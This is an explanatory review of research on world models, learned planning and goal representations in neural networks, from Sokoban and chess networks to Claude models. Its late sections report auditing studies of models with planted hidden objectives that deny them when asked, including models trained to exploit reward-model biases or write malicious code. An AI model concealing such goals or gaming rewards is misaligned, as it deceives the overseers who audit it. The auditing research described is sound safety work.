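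Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, prove that agents which can achieve a set of aims stated in language must have a partial world model, covering the combinations of situation and action that serve those aims. For example, a robot arm next to a block can pick it up, but an arm across the room cannot, so a planner can ignore attempts from there. In their experiments with a robot arm and blocks on a table, a partial model left fewer options to search and led to higher rewards than a full one.

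These theorems give the minimum a network must learn, and it may learn more. Richens and colleagues point out that succeeding at a fairly small set of simple goals can require enough knowledge, in principle, to achieve any goal in the same environment. A compact description of the world might also be easier to learn than a separate set of facts for each goal, as people who expect training to favour simple networks would predict. So the training goals alone can't show that a network lacks a broader model, and researchers have to test for one.

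### Othello boards and taxi routes

Networks that predict sequences make good test cases because researchers know exactly what world produced the data. In effect, such a network has a single training goal, to predict the next item, so it needs information about the world only if that information affects the next item.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They never showed it a board or told it the rules, but after training on randomly generated games, its top choice of move was illegal only about 0.01% of the time. A small nonlinear probe could read the contents of each square from the network's activations with an error of 1.7%. When Li and colleagues edited the activations to represent a different board, the network mostly predicted moves that were legal on that board, even when the board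 couldn't occur in a real game. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that a simple linear probe also works well if it classifies discs as the current player's or the opponent's instead of as black or white.

This is strong evidence that the network represents the board and uses that representation. But Richens and colleagues distinguish representing the current state from having a world model, which in their sense predicts what each action will lead to. To keep its board up to date, the Othello network has to work out which discs each move flips, and it may do so without any general rule.

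*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 forum post by several interpretability researchers, presents evidence that the network uses many local rules. One neuron seems to respond when a player has just moved on A4 and B4 and C4 are occupied, and it then helps update the squares in that row. Enough overlapping rules can track the board accurately almost all the time. Unlike the actual rules of Othello, they may fail in positions that were rare in training.

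In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) looked for such gaps using behaviour alone. If two sequences of moves lead to the same state, a network with the right world model should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different states, it should allow at least one continuation after one sequence but not after the other. A network can fail these tests even if nearly all of its next steps are legal, since many different states allow the same next step.

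Vafa and colleagues trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The networks almost always produced legal turns and found valid routes, but the street maps that the researchers reconstructed from their output contained streets that don't exist, some in physically impossible positions. The networks also performed badly when they had to take detours. Vafa told MIT News that closing 1% of the possible streets cut accuracy from nearly 100% to 67%.

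Networks trained on random walks through the city did much better on these tests than networks trained on the shortest routes, though their maps weren't perfect either. In Othello, training on random games also gave a more coherent world model than training on championship games. Strong players avoid most bad moves, just as a shortest route avoids most side streets, so a network can predict both well without learning what happens after those moves or where those streets lead. This fits the idea that networks learn broader world models when their training covers a wider range of situations.

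Vafa and other colleagues then tested such networks on new tasks in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a network on the orbits of simulated planets until it predicted their positions very accurately, and then fine-tuned it to predict the forces on them. A network that had learned Newton's law of gravitation should have done this easily. Instead, the formulas that fitted its predictions made no physical sense and varied from one sample of solar systems to another. When the researchers gave Othello networks new tasks, the networks tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. They had merged those boards much as the robot merged the rooms with apples and bread, because telling them apart hadn't helped to predict the next move.

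These results are harder to apply to large language models, which are trained to predict text on almost every subject, so their training rewards knowing much more about how the world works. Researchers have decoded maps of simple grids from some of these models. But even a wide range of training goals can leave gaps in what a model learns. Before trusting such a system with a new goal, engineers could look for outcomes that were equally good under the old goals but not under the new one, and check whether the system can predict which of them its actions will produce.

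## Whether trained networks search

A network can have a good world model and still act from habit, so evidence of a world model isn't evidence of planning. Researchers can ask whether a network represents the future and uses it to choose its next action, whether it compares alternatives, and whether the same comparison would work for a different objective, which retargeting requires. At a fork where the left path leads to food, an agent could represent "left, then food" simply because it always goes left. Or it could compare the two paths by a method that works only for food.

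### A network that plays Sokoban

The best-understood case is a small network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make a level unsolvable.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An investigation of model-free planning*, tested whether a network could learn to plan without a built-in planning algorithm. Their network's memory has the same layout as the board, with a set of numbers for each square, and each update combines the numbers for neighbouring squares. The version that later researchers studied most has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. Although the network never received a model of how boxes move, it rivalled agents with explicit planning algorithms. It solved more levels when it could run extra updates before its first move.

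Researchers give it that time by showing it the same board repeatedly and ignoring the moves it picks. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own copy in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* and report that six of these thinking steps raise its success rate by 4.7%. The extra time mainly prevents early mistakes. On levels that the network solved only with six thinking steps, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too soon without them.

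The network also sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, even though every step lowered its score. Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that circling gave it time to plan. Giving it six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles. When they retrained the network with an option to stand still for a smaller penalty, it replaced many of its circles with waiting.

### Plans that researchers can read and edit

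Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the agent's plan. They trained one probe to predict, for each square, the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, if any, and another to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto it. Each probe was given only the 32 numbers that one layer stored for that square, but did far better than a similar probe that was given what was on the square. The memory therefore contained information about the agent's future moves that wasn't visible on the square.

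Drawn as arrows on the board, the box predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Some routes grew forwards from a box, others backwards from a target until they met a box or another route, and several could grow at once. In one level, the network first planned to push a box into a corridor, which would have cut the player off from another box. Within a few updates, it switched to a longer route that left the corridor open. In other levels, it planned to push two boxes to the same target and then redirected one of them.

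Routes also formed on boards with extra boxes, and even on boards with no player, where nothing could move. When the experimenters added a wall across a planned route, the network found a way around it. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the network sometimes kept to the old route. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often each behavior occurs.

To find out whether the network uses its plans, Bush and colleagues edited them. A probe recognises a direction $k$ by a list of weights $w_k$. Adding this list to the memory $g$ of one square,

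$$g' = g + w_k,$$

makes the memory look as if the network plans to move in direction $k$ there. They built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the player, and 200 with a short and a long route for a box. The network normally took the short one. They wrote "never" along the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one, then counted how often the network solved the level by the long route:

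| Layer edited | Player's route | Player's route, random edit | Box's route | Box's route, random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

The random edits were about as large as the real ones, so disturbance alone can't explain the difference. On harder, standard levels, Taufeeque and colleagues changed the direction of a box as intended about half the time. In 82.5% of cases, at least one of the three alternative directions worked. After they stopped inserting a bad plan, the network usually formed a better one.

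This is strong evidence that the network represents future moves and acts on them. In 2024 there was less evidence that it compared alternatives. Taufeeque and colleagues couldn't find a stored estimate of how good each plan was, and the benefit of thinking time didn't correlate with how many positions A* had to explore. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network didn't search by generating several plans and choosing the best.

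### How the network builds a plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, reached a different conclusion after examining the weights. The network has 96 channels, each storing one number per square. The researchers classed 59 of these as path channels, where a high number on a square usually means that a box or the player will move from there in a particular direction. Erasing what the path channels carried over from one step to the next cut the success rate by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for 37 path channels chosen at random.

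The plan grows through the weights that connect these channels. Suppose a box is in the first square of a corridor and the target is in the fifth. The network detects the box and activates "push right" on square 1. It also detects the target and activates "push right" on square 4, where the last push has to start. At the next update, one set of weights copies the activity forwards to square 2, and another copies it backwards to square 3. The plan now covers every push the box needs. (The real network has several channels for each direction.)

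Taufeeque and colleagues call these weights plan extension kernels. They form part of a world model, because they encode that pushing a box right moves it one square right. The weights that extend a plan round corners are weaker, so the network mostly extends a route in a straight line until something blocks it.

Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity. If there is a wall on square 3, the same weights carry the negative value back along the route and weaken the pushes planned on squares 2 and 1, so another route can replace this one. In one level, the researchers made the negative values near a wall positive, and the network planned a route through the wall. They repeated this kind of edit on cases from 512 levels in which part of a plan had suddenly faded. The edit prevented the fading in 85% of cases for channels that store distant moves and 49% for channels that store imminent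 ones.

If two routes remain, their channels suppress each other until only the stronger one is active. When the researchers cut the connections between two such channels, both routes stayed active. So the network compares alternatives, but the strength of a route's activity serves as both the plan and an estimate of the route's value. This may be why the 2024 study found no separate estimate of value.

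It also explains why the network can be made to take the longer of two routes, although training penalised every step and it normally takes the shorter. The researchers started the network with two partly built routes, one 13 squares long and one 7, each with two squares missing. The network took the longer one, whose activity was stronger when it reached the target. When the longer route had three squares missing and the shorter one had two, the network took the shorter. It seems to take short routes only because it usually finishes building them first.

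Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that this network is a mesa-optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. The evidence for search is good, but the evidence for an explicit, separate objective is weaker, because what they call the value function is the same activity that encodes the routes, so replacing it would change the plan. They found similar channels and weights in four more networks trained from different random starting points. They still can't explain some behaviour, such as how the network decides when to switch from one box to another.

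### Whether the Sokoban search would serve another goal

The network reads its targets from the board, as the robot with the numbered boxes reads its note. If a target were moved and the network made a new plan, that would show only that it responds to a visible goal of the kind it was trained on. Bush and colleagues' edits changed the route, but the box still ended up on a target. None of these experiments gave the network a different kind of goal, such as keeping the boxes as far apart as possible.

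Judging from its weights, the Sokoban network might be able to pursue some new goals but not others. The extension kernels depend on how boxes move, not on what is at the end of the route, so an engineer who made the network detect a target on an empty square could probably get it to push a box there. This would be real retargeting within a narrow range, similar to Wentworth's distance formula, which worked for any square in the maze. But a goal such as keeping boxes apart doesn't specify a final square, so the network would have nowhere to start its backward routes and would need a different way to evaluate plans. The network therefore falls well short of general-purpose search, even if its method would work for many destinations.

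### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a strong chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a hand-written tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the tree search. They used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version didn't. In each one, the player makes a move, the opponent replies and the player moves again.

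For each puzzle, the researchers created a slightly different position, for example by removing a piece, and patched activations from it into the original, one square at a time. Patching the square where the player's second move would land had an unusually large effect. In one layer, the average effect was equivalent to cutting the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. Excluding that square, the first move's landing square and the altered square, the most sensitive square in each puzzle had on average less than a third of this effect, measured in log odds.

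Leela also has attention connections, which let one square draw information from another. Jenner and colleagues set one of these roughly 1.5 million connections to zero, which stopped the first move's landing square from drawing information from the second move's. In more than 10% of puzzles, the effect was at least as large as a drop from 50% to 18% in the probability Leela gave the correct move. A simple probe could also predict the player's second move with 92% accuracy.

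These experiments followed only the winning line, so they couldn't show that Leela compares it with other lines. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that the network considers several sequences of moves and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How it looks ahead varies a lot with the position.

Leela can also find the right move and then not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would choose if its computation stopped at each layer. They found 8,648 difficult puzzles in which an earlier layer chose the winning move but the final output didn't, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. Jenner and colleagues' tests gave similar results on the failed puzzles as on the solved ones, with somewhat smaller effects, so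 the look-ahead still seemed to be working.

About 87% of the failed puzzles involved a sacrifice, and in 68% Leela played a quiet move instead. When Sandmann and colleagues steered the network away from safe play, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong in this way. In 97% of the failed puzzles, a separate output of the network, which predicts who will win, rated the position after the winning move above the position after the move Leela chose.

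So Leela fails the criterion that nothing in the network besides the look-ahead should steer its play. If an engineer gave the look-ahead a new objective, the later layers might still bias Leela toward safe moves. The studies also don't show whether the look-ahead would work for any goal other than winning, since that was the goal in every puzzle.

### Foraging agents

*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) trained agents to survive in ForageWorld, a simulated landscape of 96 by 96 squares with food, water and predators. Each agent sees only the 9 by 11 squares around it, so it has to remember where things are. The agents explored each new landscape and then returned fairly directly to useful places, preferring those where they had seen more food and met fewer predators. A probe of an agent's memory could predict the agent's position 50 to 100 steps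 ahead better than chance.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe this as planning-like behaviour, but it is much weaker evidence than the Sokoban studies. An agent with regular habits has a predictable future even if it doesn't plan, and the probe doesn't show that the agent uses these predictions. The probe also worked only when the agents had extra training in reporting their current position. It could not read position information above chance in agents trained on reward alone, and those agents did worse in large landscapes.

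### Words planned in advance

A language model produces one piece of text at a time, but it can prepare for what comes later. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. When the first line ended in "grab it", the model ended the second with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it began the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they also activated "green", it wrote a line that led naturally to "green", even though "green" doesn't rhyme with "grab it".

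This is good evidence that the model represents a future word and builds a sentence towards it. Two candidates were active at once, but that doesn't show the model predicted the result of using each and chose the better one. The experiment with "green" comes closer to retargeting, because the same sentence-building process worked with an ending the researchers chose, though the goal lasted for only one line. Taufeeque and colleagues also note that explanations like these are valid only for the prompts tested, whereas an analysis of weights applies to every input.

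Other studies have used probes. In *Future Lens*, Pal and colleagues (2023) could often predict several upcoming words from the activations at one position. Men and colleagues (2024) decoded future steps in a block-stacking task. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong and colleagues (2025) predicted properties of an answer, such as its length, before the model began to write it. But a question often determines roughly how long its answer will be, so a probe can predict the length even if the model has no plan.

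Models trained to reason can also compare alternatives in writing. Bush and colleagues see a similarity between how the Sokoban network revises its plans and how DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained largely by reinforcement learning, corrects itself as it reasons. A model that writes out two approaches and picks one may be using its text to search, even if it does no search while producing each word. But its written reasons may not be what caused its choice. Taufeeque and colleagues consider it unresolved whether such systems internally optimise a goal.

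### Arithmetic without a general method

Language models also do some tasks with collections of narrow rules. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined how several models did simple arithmetic. It found that many neurons each respond to a pattern in the numbers and make certain answers more likely. One neuron might respond when the answer falls within a certain range. The models combine many of these weak clues to reach an answer. The study found neither a complete table of memorised answers nor a general method like the one children learn at school.

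Lindsey and colleagues found something similar when Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the answer at around 92, while another used the 6 and the 9 to compute the last digit, 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, which did not match what the pathways had done.

These results support the heuristics view for arithmetic, but they are weak evidence about whether the same models search on other tasks, because adding two numbers doesn't require comparing courses of action. Finding narrow rules also doesn't rule out search. Each extension kernel in the Sokoban network is a simple local rule, and the network searches by applying these rules repeatedly. Obstacles weaken some routes, and the network keeps the strongest. Researchers therefore have to examine how the rules work together to distinguish search from a bag of heuristics.

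### Grading the systems

The evidence differs a great deal between systems and between claims:

| System | Uses a represented future | Compares alternatives | Comparison works for another objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban network | Strong evidence | Strong evidence for routes | Plausible for new destinations; untested for other kinds of goal |
| Leela's network | Strong evidence on difficult puzzles | Some evidence | Untested |
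| ForageWorld agents | Future position decodable; use untested | Choices reflect several factors, but the mechanism is unknown | Untested |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku writing rhymes | Strong evidence in the tested poems | Several candidates, but no clear comparison | Accepts a new final word; broader goals untested |

To start on the last column, researchers could make the Sokoban network detect a target on an empty square and check whether it still avoids dead ends on the way there. They could also briefly fine-tune Leela to keep as many pawns as possible, then repeat the patching experiments. If the look-ahead is reusable, the same attention connections should carry information about future moves that save pawns. If the network has to learn new connections, its look-ahead was probably specialised for winning.

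## Whether a goal can be found inside a network and rewritten

An early attempt to retarget a trained network, in 2023, used a small one that looks for cheese in mazes.

### Cheese or the corner

Langosco and colleagues trained this network, as well as the agent that kept going to the right after they moved the coin. They were studying goal misgeneralisation, in which a system stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal its designers didn't intend. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right corner.

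Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, tried to predict whether the network would go to the cheese or the corner. They used about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the two split at some square. Three distances were useful: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the straight-line distance from the split to the cheese, and the number of steps from the split to the cheese. A simple statistical model using these was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese".

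The network seemed to respond to both the number of steps to the cheese and the straight-line distance, although Mini and colleagues were less confident about the effect of straight-line distance. A planner trying to reach the cheese quickly would take into account the number of steps but not the straight-line distance. If they are right, seeing cheese nearby makes the network more likely to pursue it, much as walking past a cookie jar makes someone want a cookie.

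A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly matches the layout of the maze. Mini and colleagues picked out by eye 11 channels whose high values followed the cheese. They replaced the activations in these channels with those from another maze. The network's preferred move at the split changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, but in only 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mostly through the cheese's location, but they also carry other information.

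Next, they set one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value. The network often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure how well this worked, they removed the cheese and calculated the probability of a correct move along the route to each target. In 13-by-13 mazes, this probability averaged 0.647 with one edited activation and 0.695 with an edit to all 11 channels. An agent that made each move correctly with probability 0.647 would complete ten moves without an error only about 1% of the time, though it could still reach the target by correcting its mistakes.

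Moving the real cheese redirected the network better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking it. Targets far from the usual route to the corner were the hardest to reach. When the researchers copied in activations from mazes with cheese at the bottom right, the network still usually went to the top right.

### Whether the edit changed a goal

The study suits both sides of the argument about search and heuristics. Someone who hopes to retarget networks can point out that one edited number sent this one to a new place, and that it still knew how to get round the walls. Someone who thinks agents are bundles of heuristics can reply that the network had at least two goals, that the situation affected which one it pursued, and that the edit controlled only one of them. (Alex Turner, who helped propose shard theory, supervised the study.)

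Another of its experiments supports the heuristics view. Mini and colleagues subtracted the difference that the cheese made to the network's activations (the cheese vector), and the network became much less likely to go for the cheese. Adding a similar vector for the corner drew it further into the corner. Doing both at once produced both effects, which suggests two partly independent influences. But adding the cheese vector didn't increase cheese-seeking, and subtracting the corner vector didn't reduce corner-seeking, so neither vector simply controlled the strength of a goal.

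The edits also probably did not change a goal. The 11 channels encode where the cheese is, which is a belief. Subtracting the cheese numbers usually had the same effect as hiding the cheese. A planner whose only goal was cheese would respond the same way to a false belief about where the cheese was. For the robot with four boxes, the equivalent is changing its record of which box holds the apples, but not the note that gives apples as its goal. To change the goal itself, researchers would have to make the network seek another object in a maze that also contains cheese.

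The distinction matters little to an engineer who only wants the network to go to a particular place. But a more capable system might get there, find no cheese and start looking for it again.

### A language model in a grid world

Language models take many of their goals from written instructions, so anyone can change those goals by changing the text. It is harder to find out whether anything else influences what the model does. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B a text picture of a grid with walls and told it to reach a goal square one move at a time.

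A nonlinear probe trained to read the contents of each square from the model's activations got about 70% of squares right. In 11-by-11 grids it reached 76%, compared with 39% for a linear probe. The resulting maps placed the agent and the goal within about two squares of their true positions on average, but missed many of the walls.

Arghal and colleagues then checked the model's moves against these maps. On average, 82.5% of moves were the best available on the decoded map. Of the moves that were mistakes in the real grid, 58% were correct on the decoded map. They infer that the model often failed because its map was poor, not because it wasn't pursuing the goal. Some of these matches are probably luck. In an open grid, two of the four directions often lead towards the goal, so some mistakes will be correct even on a badly wrong map. The share of mistakes that were correct on the decoded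 map was 88% in fairly open grids and only 37% in mazes, as one would expect if luck played a part. The real grid also predicted the model's moves better than the decoded map did at every grid size, so the probe must have missed some of what the model knew.

Another probe tested for plans. It correctly predicted the model's next move 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% of the time afterwards. Before the model reasoned, the probe predicted all of the next five moves correctly 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Random guessing is easy to beat, because an agent in a corridor often repeats the same move.

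In the experiment most relevant to goals, the model always fetched a key and reached the goal when a locked door blocked the way. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. It made few bad moves, but 75% of them were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67% of the time.

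This resembles the test with the bread beside the robot's path, and the result is roughly what the heuristics view predicts. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with its instructions. But the prompt also explained what keys and doors were for, so the model might have been aiming only to reach the goal and mistakenly believed that the key would help. Asking the model whether it needed the key would be a simple way to start distinguishing these explanations.

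### The belief-action gap

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), who include several of the same researchers, tried to fit beliefs, values and a decision rule to this model all at once. They studied 3,194 decisions in a nine-by-nine grid with a key, a locked door and a goal.

For beliefs, they trained probes to estimate where the agent was, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. Multiplying the three estimates, and rescaling them to cover only possible situations, gave a probability $\hat q(s)$ for each state $s$. For values, they looked for a score $g(s)$, computed from the model's activations in each state, that best predicted its actions under the rule

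$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\left(g(T(s,a))\right)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\left(g(T(s,a'))\right)},$$

where $T(s,a)$ is the state that action $a$ leads to. The belief-action gap is then the value the model gives up by not taking the best action according to its own estimated beliefs and values:

$$R = \max_{a'}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\hat q}\left[g(T(s,a'))\right] - \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\hat q}\left[g(T(s,a))\right].$$

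Suppose the probes give a 60% chance that the agent is in one square and a 40% chance that it is in another. Going up is worth 10 from the first square and 0 from the second, an average of 6. Going right is worth 2 and 8, an average of 4.4. If the agent goes right, it gives up an average of 1.6. If its square were certain, choosing the best move for each square would average 9.2, which is 3.2 more than always going up. Okcu and colleagues measure this loss from uncertainty separately, so that they don't attribute it to the agent's choice.

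After the model reasoned, the average gap fell from 0.467 to 0.268, but its decoded beliefs became less precise. In states that weren't in the probes' training data, the best guess of the agent's position was within one square of the truth 95.5% of the time before reasoning and 60.8% afterwards. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can bring the model's actions closer to its beliefs without making its beliefs about the grid more precise.

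The main weakness is in the fitted values. In states held out from the fitting, they predicted 29.2% of the model's actions before reasoning and 45.2% afterwards, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four actions. A large gap could mean that the model failed to act on its beliefs and values, or that the fitted values weren't its own. The researchers also fitted separate values for before and after reasoning, so the gap may have shrunk partly because the second set fitted better.

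The fitting method can work well. In a separate test in a grid with four rooms, it predicted 96.0% of an optimal planner's actions from the language model's activations, but only 45.4% of the language model's own actions. So the activations contained enough information to choose well, and the difficulty was in describing what the model did. The method gives each state a single value, averaged over every visit, so it can't capture a preference that depends on what the model has just written. Smolin and Wilder found that a model's probability estimates varied with its latest reasoning, and its preferences among actions may too.

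The experiment is therefore evidence against one simple version of the three-part account, in which the model has a fixed value for each state and moves towards the state with the highest value. A version with more flexible values might fit better, but it would also be harder to refute.

Okcu and colleagues also stopped the model at many points in its reasoning and made it choose an action. Its preferred action changed about six times per decision on average and typically settled halfway through the reasoning. At some of these points, they also asked it factual questions about its current situation. Of 682 changes of preference, only 14 came with a change in whether its answers were correct. This doesn't rule out planning, because a planner can change its mind by working out where a route leads, without learning anything new about its current situation.

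### Changing the text or the activations

Okcu and colleagues then tried to change the model's decisions by taking part of the reasoning from one decision and putting it after the prompt from another. The model gave the action that matched the transplanted reasoning a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and the action that matched the prompt only 0.13 to 0.17. Even adding one sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct nearly always changed its preference, unless it was already at least 95% sure, in which case the sentence still worked 62.5% of the time.

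Editing the activations had much less effect. The researchers edited up to 12 tokens (words or pieces of words) at the end of the reasoning, where a probe could measure how decided the model was. Steering towards a chosen action worked 3.6% of the time, the same as a random edit of equal size. Replacing all the activations in that stretch with those from another decision worked 20.8% of the time at the best layer. The edits may have had little effect because the model could still use the rest of its reasoning, which they left unchanged. Similarly, Arghal and colleagues changed the model's moves only when they patched every layer at once.

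The transplants show that written reasoning strongly influences this model, but they don't isolate a goal. Every run had the same goal, and a piece of reasoning contains beliefs about the grid, a partial plan and often a favoured action. Like the patch on network B in the example with the boxes, the transplant may have carried over a finished decision.

If steering had succeeded, that result would have needed checking too. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) argues that an edit can change a model's answer without recreating any state the model normally computes and uses.

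### Utilities fitted to a model's choices

Instead of looking for a goal in one task, researchers can ask a model to choose between many pairs of outcomes and see whether its choices fit a single ranking. Mazeika and colleagues did this in *Utility Engineering* (2025), with 510 outcomes on subjects from fitness to power-seeking. They used a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is then

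$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ turns the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the language model should choose $x$ 84% of the time.

This fitted larger models better. They also answered the same comparison more consistently and had fewer preference cycles, in which a model prefers $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent values emerge as models grow.

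Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, point out that it is easy to fit a utility function to a fixed list of choices, so they tested whether a model's preferences carried over to new cases. They took 100 of the outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from worst to best. In an invented example, a patient might recover enough to sit up, to walk or to go back to work. They kept only the sets that another model, GPT-5.5, ranked in the intended order. They then compared every version with 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times each.

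A model that prefers a patient's being able to walk to some other outcome should also prefer the patient's going back to work to that outcome. So the share of choices that favour the patient should never fall as the recovery improves. These are the percentages of comparisons that passed:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
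| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped every model, but the largest model was less consistent than the middle one. The test is strict because a single dip anywhere in the seven versions counts as a failure. If each of the six steps went the right way 95% of the time, independently of the others, only 74% of comparisons would pass. The best result in the table is therefore compatible with fairly orderly preferences. If the steps are independent, a pass rate of 25% would mean that about one step in five went wrong.

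The second study shows that the utilities in the first may be a poor guide to choices outside the original list, which is where engineers would most need them. It doesn't show that those utilities were a poor fit, because the two studies used different tests. Even perfectly consistent choices wouldn't show that a model stores a utility function, for the same reason that a representation theorem doesn't.

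### Planted objectives

Nobody has an independent record of an ordinary model's goals, so some researchers plant a disposition in a model and test whether an auditor can find it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such language models for *AuditBench*. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country, and doesn't disclose it when asked directly. An AI investigator examines the models with various tools.

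The most effective tools used other models to write many different prompts for the model under investigation, so they are good at finding out what a model tends to do. They don't locate anything inside it that engineers could rewrite.

Models were also easier to audit when the researchers had planted a behaviour through synthetic documents rather than demonstrations, and harder to audit after further training against confessing. This is a reason for caution about planted objectives in general, because a tool that finds one may be detecting traces of the planting method, which a goal that developed in ordinary training might not leave.

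### A shared workspace

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) begins with the observation that people can describe and control some of what goes on in their brains, such as a plan to visit a shop, while other processes, such as adjusting their posture, run without their noticing. In neuroscience, global workspace theory explains this by proposing that the brain makes a small amount of information available to many specialised processes at once. If a language model has a similar workspace, a goal held there could direct many of the model's abilities, and engineers would need to change that goal in only one place.

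The full study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for such a workspace in Claude models. For each token in a model's vocabulary, the researchers calculated the direction in the activations that, on average over many texts, makes the model more likely to produce that token later. At any moment only about 25 of these directions are strongly active, and together they account for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations.

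The researchers could swap one concept for another by exchanging the directions for the two concepts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 8 when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. When they swapped "spider" for "ant", it answered 6, although neither word was in the prompt. They could also change a planned rhyme, as Lindsey and colleagues had done with Claude 3.5 Haiku.

A shared goal would have to work in many tasks, so the most useful test applied the same swap to different questions. Replacing the model's representation of "France" with that of "China" changed its answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question, the swap produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. So several processes can use the same representation, but an engineer could not rely on one edit to affect them all.

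Other processes don't use the workspace. The researchers showed the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the workspace. When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, its answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it kept writing in fluent Spanish. If goals work the same way, changing one in the workspace might alter what a model says and how it reasons about its aims without changing habits that don't depend on the workspace.

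The workspace can also contain hints of a planted disposition. The active words included "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" in one trained to write malicious code. These words could help an auditor, but as Chalmers warned about lists of active concepts, the word "reward" alone doesn't show whether the model is seeking reward, predicting it or just thinking about it. Because the method works with single tokens, it could also miss a goal that takes a sentence to express.

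Most of the swaps changed a concept that the model needed for one prompt, but another experiment involved something closer to a lasting goal. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved in uninterrupted conversations, although they hadn't trained that behaviour directly. Words such as "ethical" and "honest" now appeared in its workspace, and suppressing them largely reversed the improvement. In this case, a disposition that lasted across conversations depended on representations that researchers could find and switch off. Retargeting would also require replacing it with a different aim that the model pursued just as skilfully.

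## Whether knowledge and dispositions can be changed separately

If a model's beliefs and goals are separate, training that changes one should not change the other. Researchers have tested this by training language models on one narrow behaviour and checking whether their general character changed, and by training them on false statements and checking how they then behaved.

A new belief should change behaviour even in an agent with completely separate parts. A cook who starts to suspect an egg is rotten leaves it out of the omelette, but still values a large omelette as much as before. Teaching a model false statements therefore gives evidence against separability only if it also changes what the model prefers, or how it handles subjects the statements don't mention.

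### Emergent misalignment

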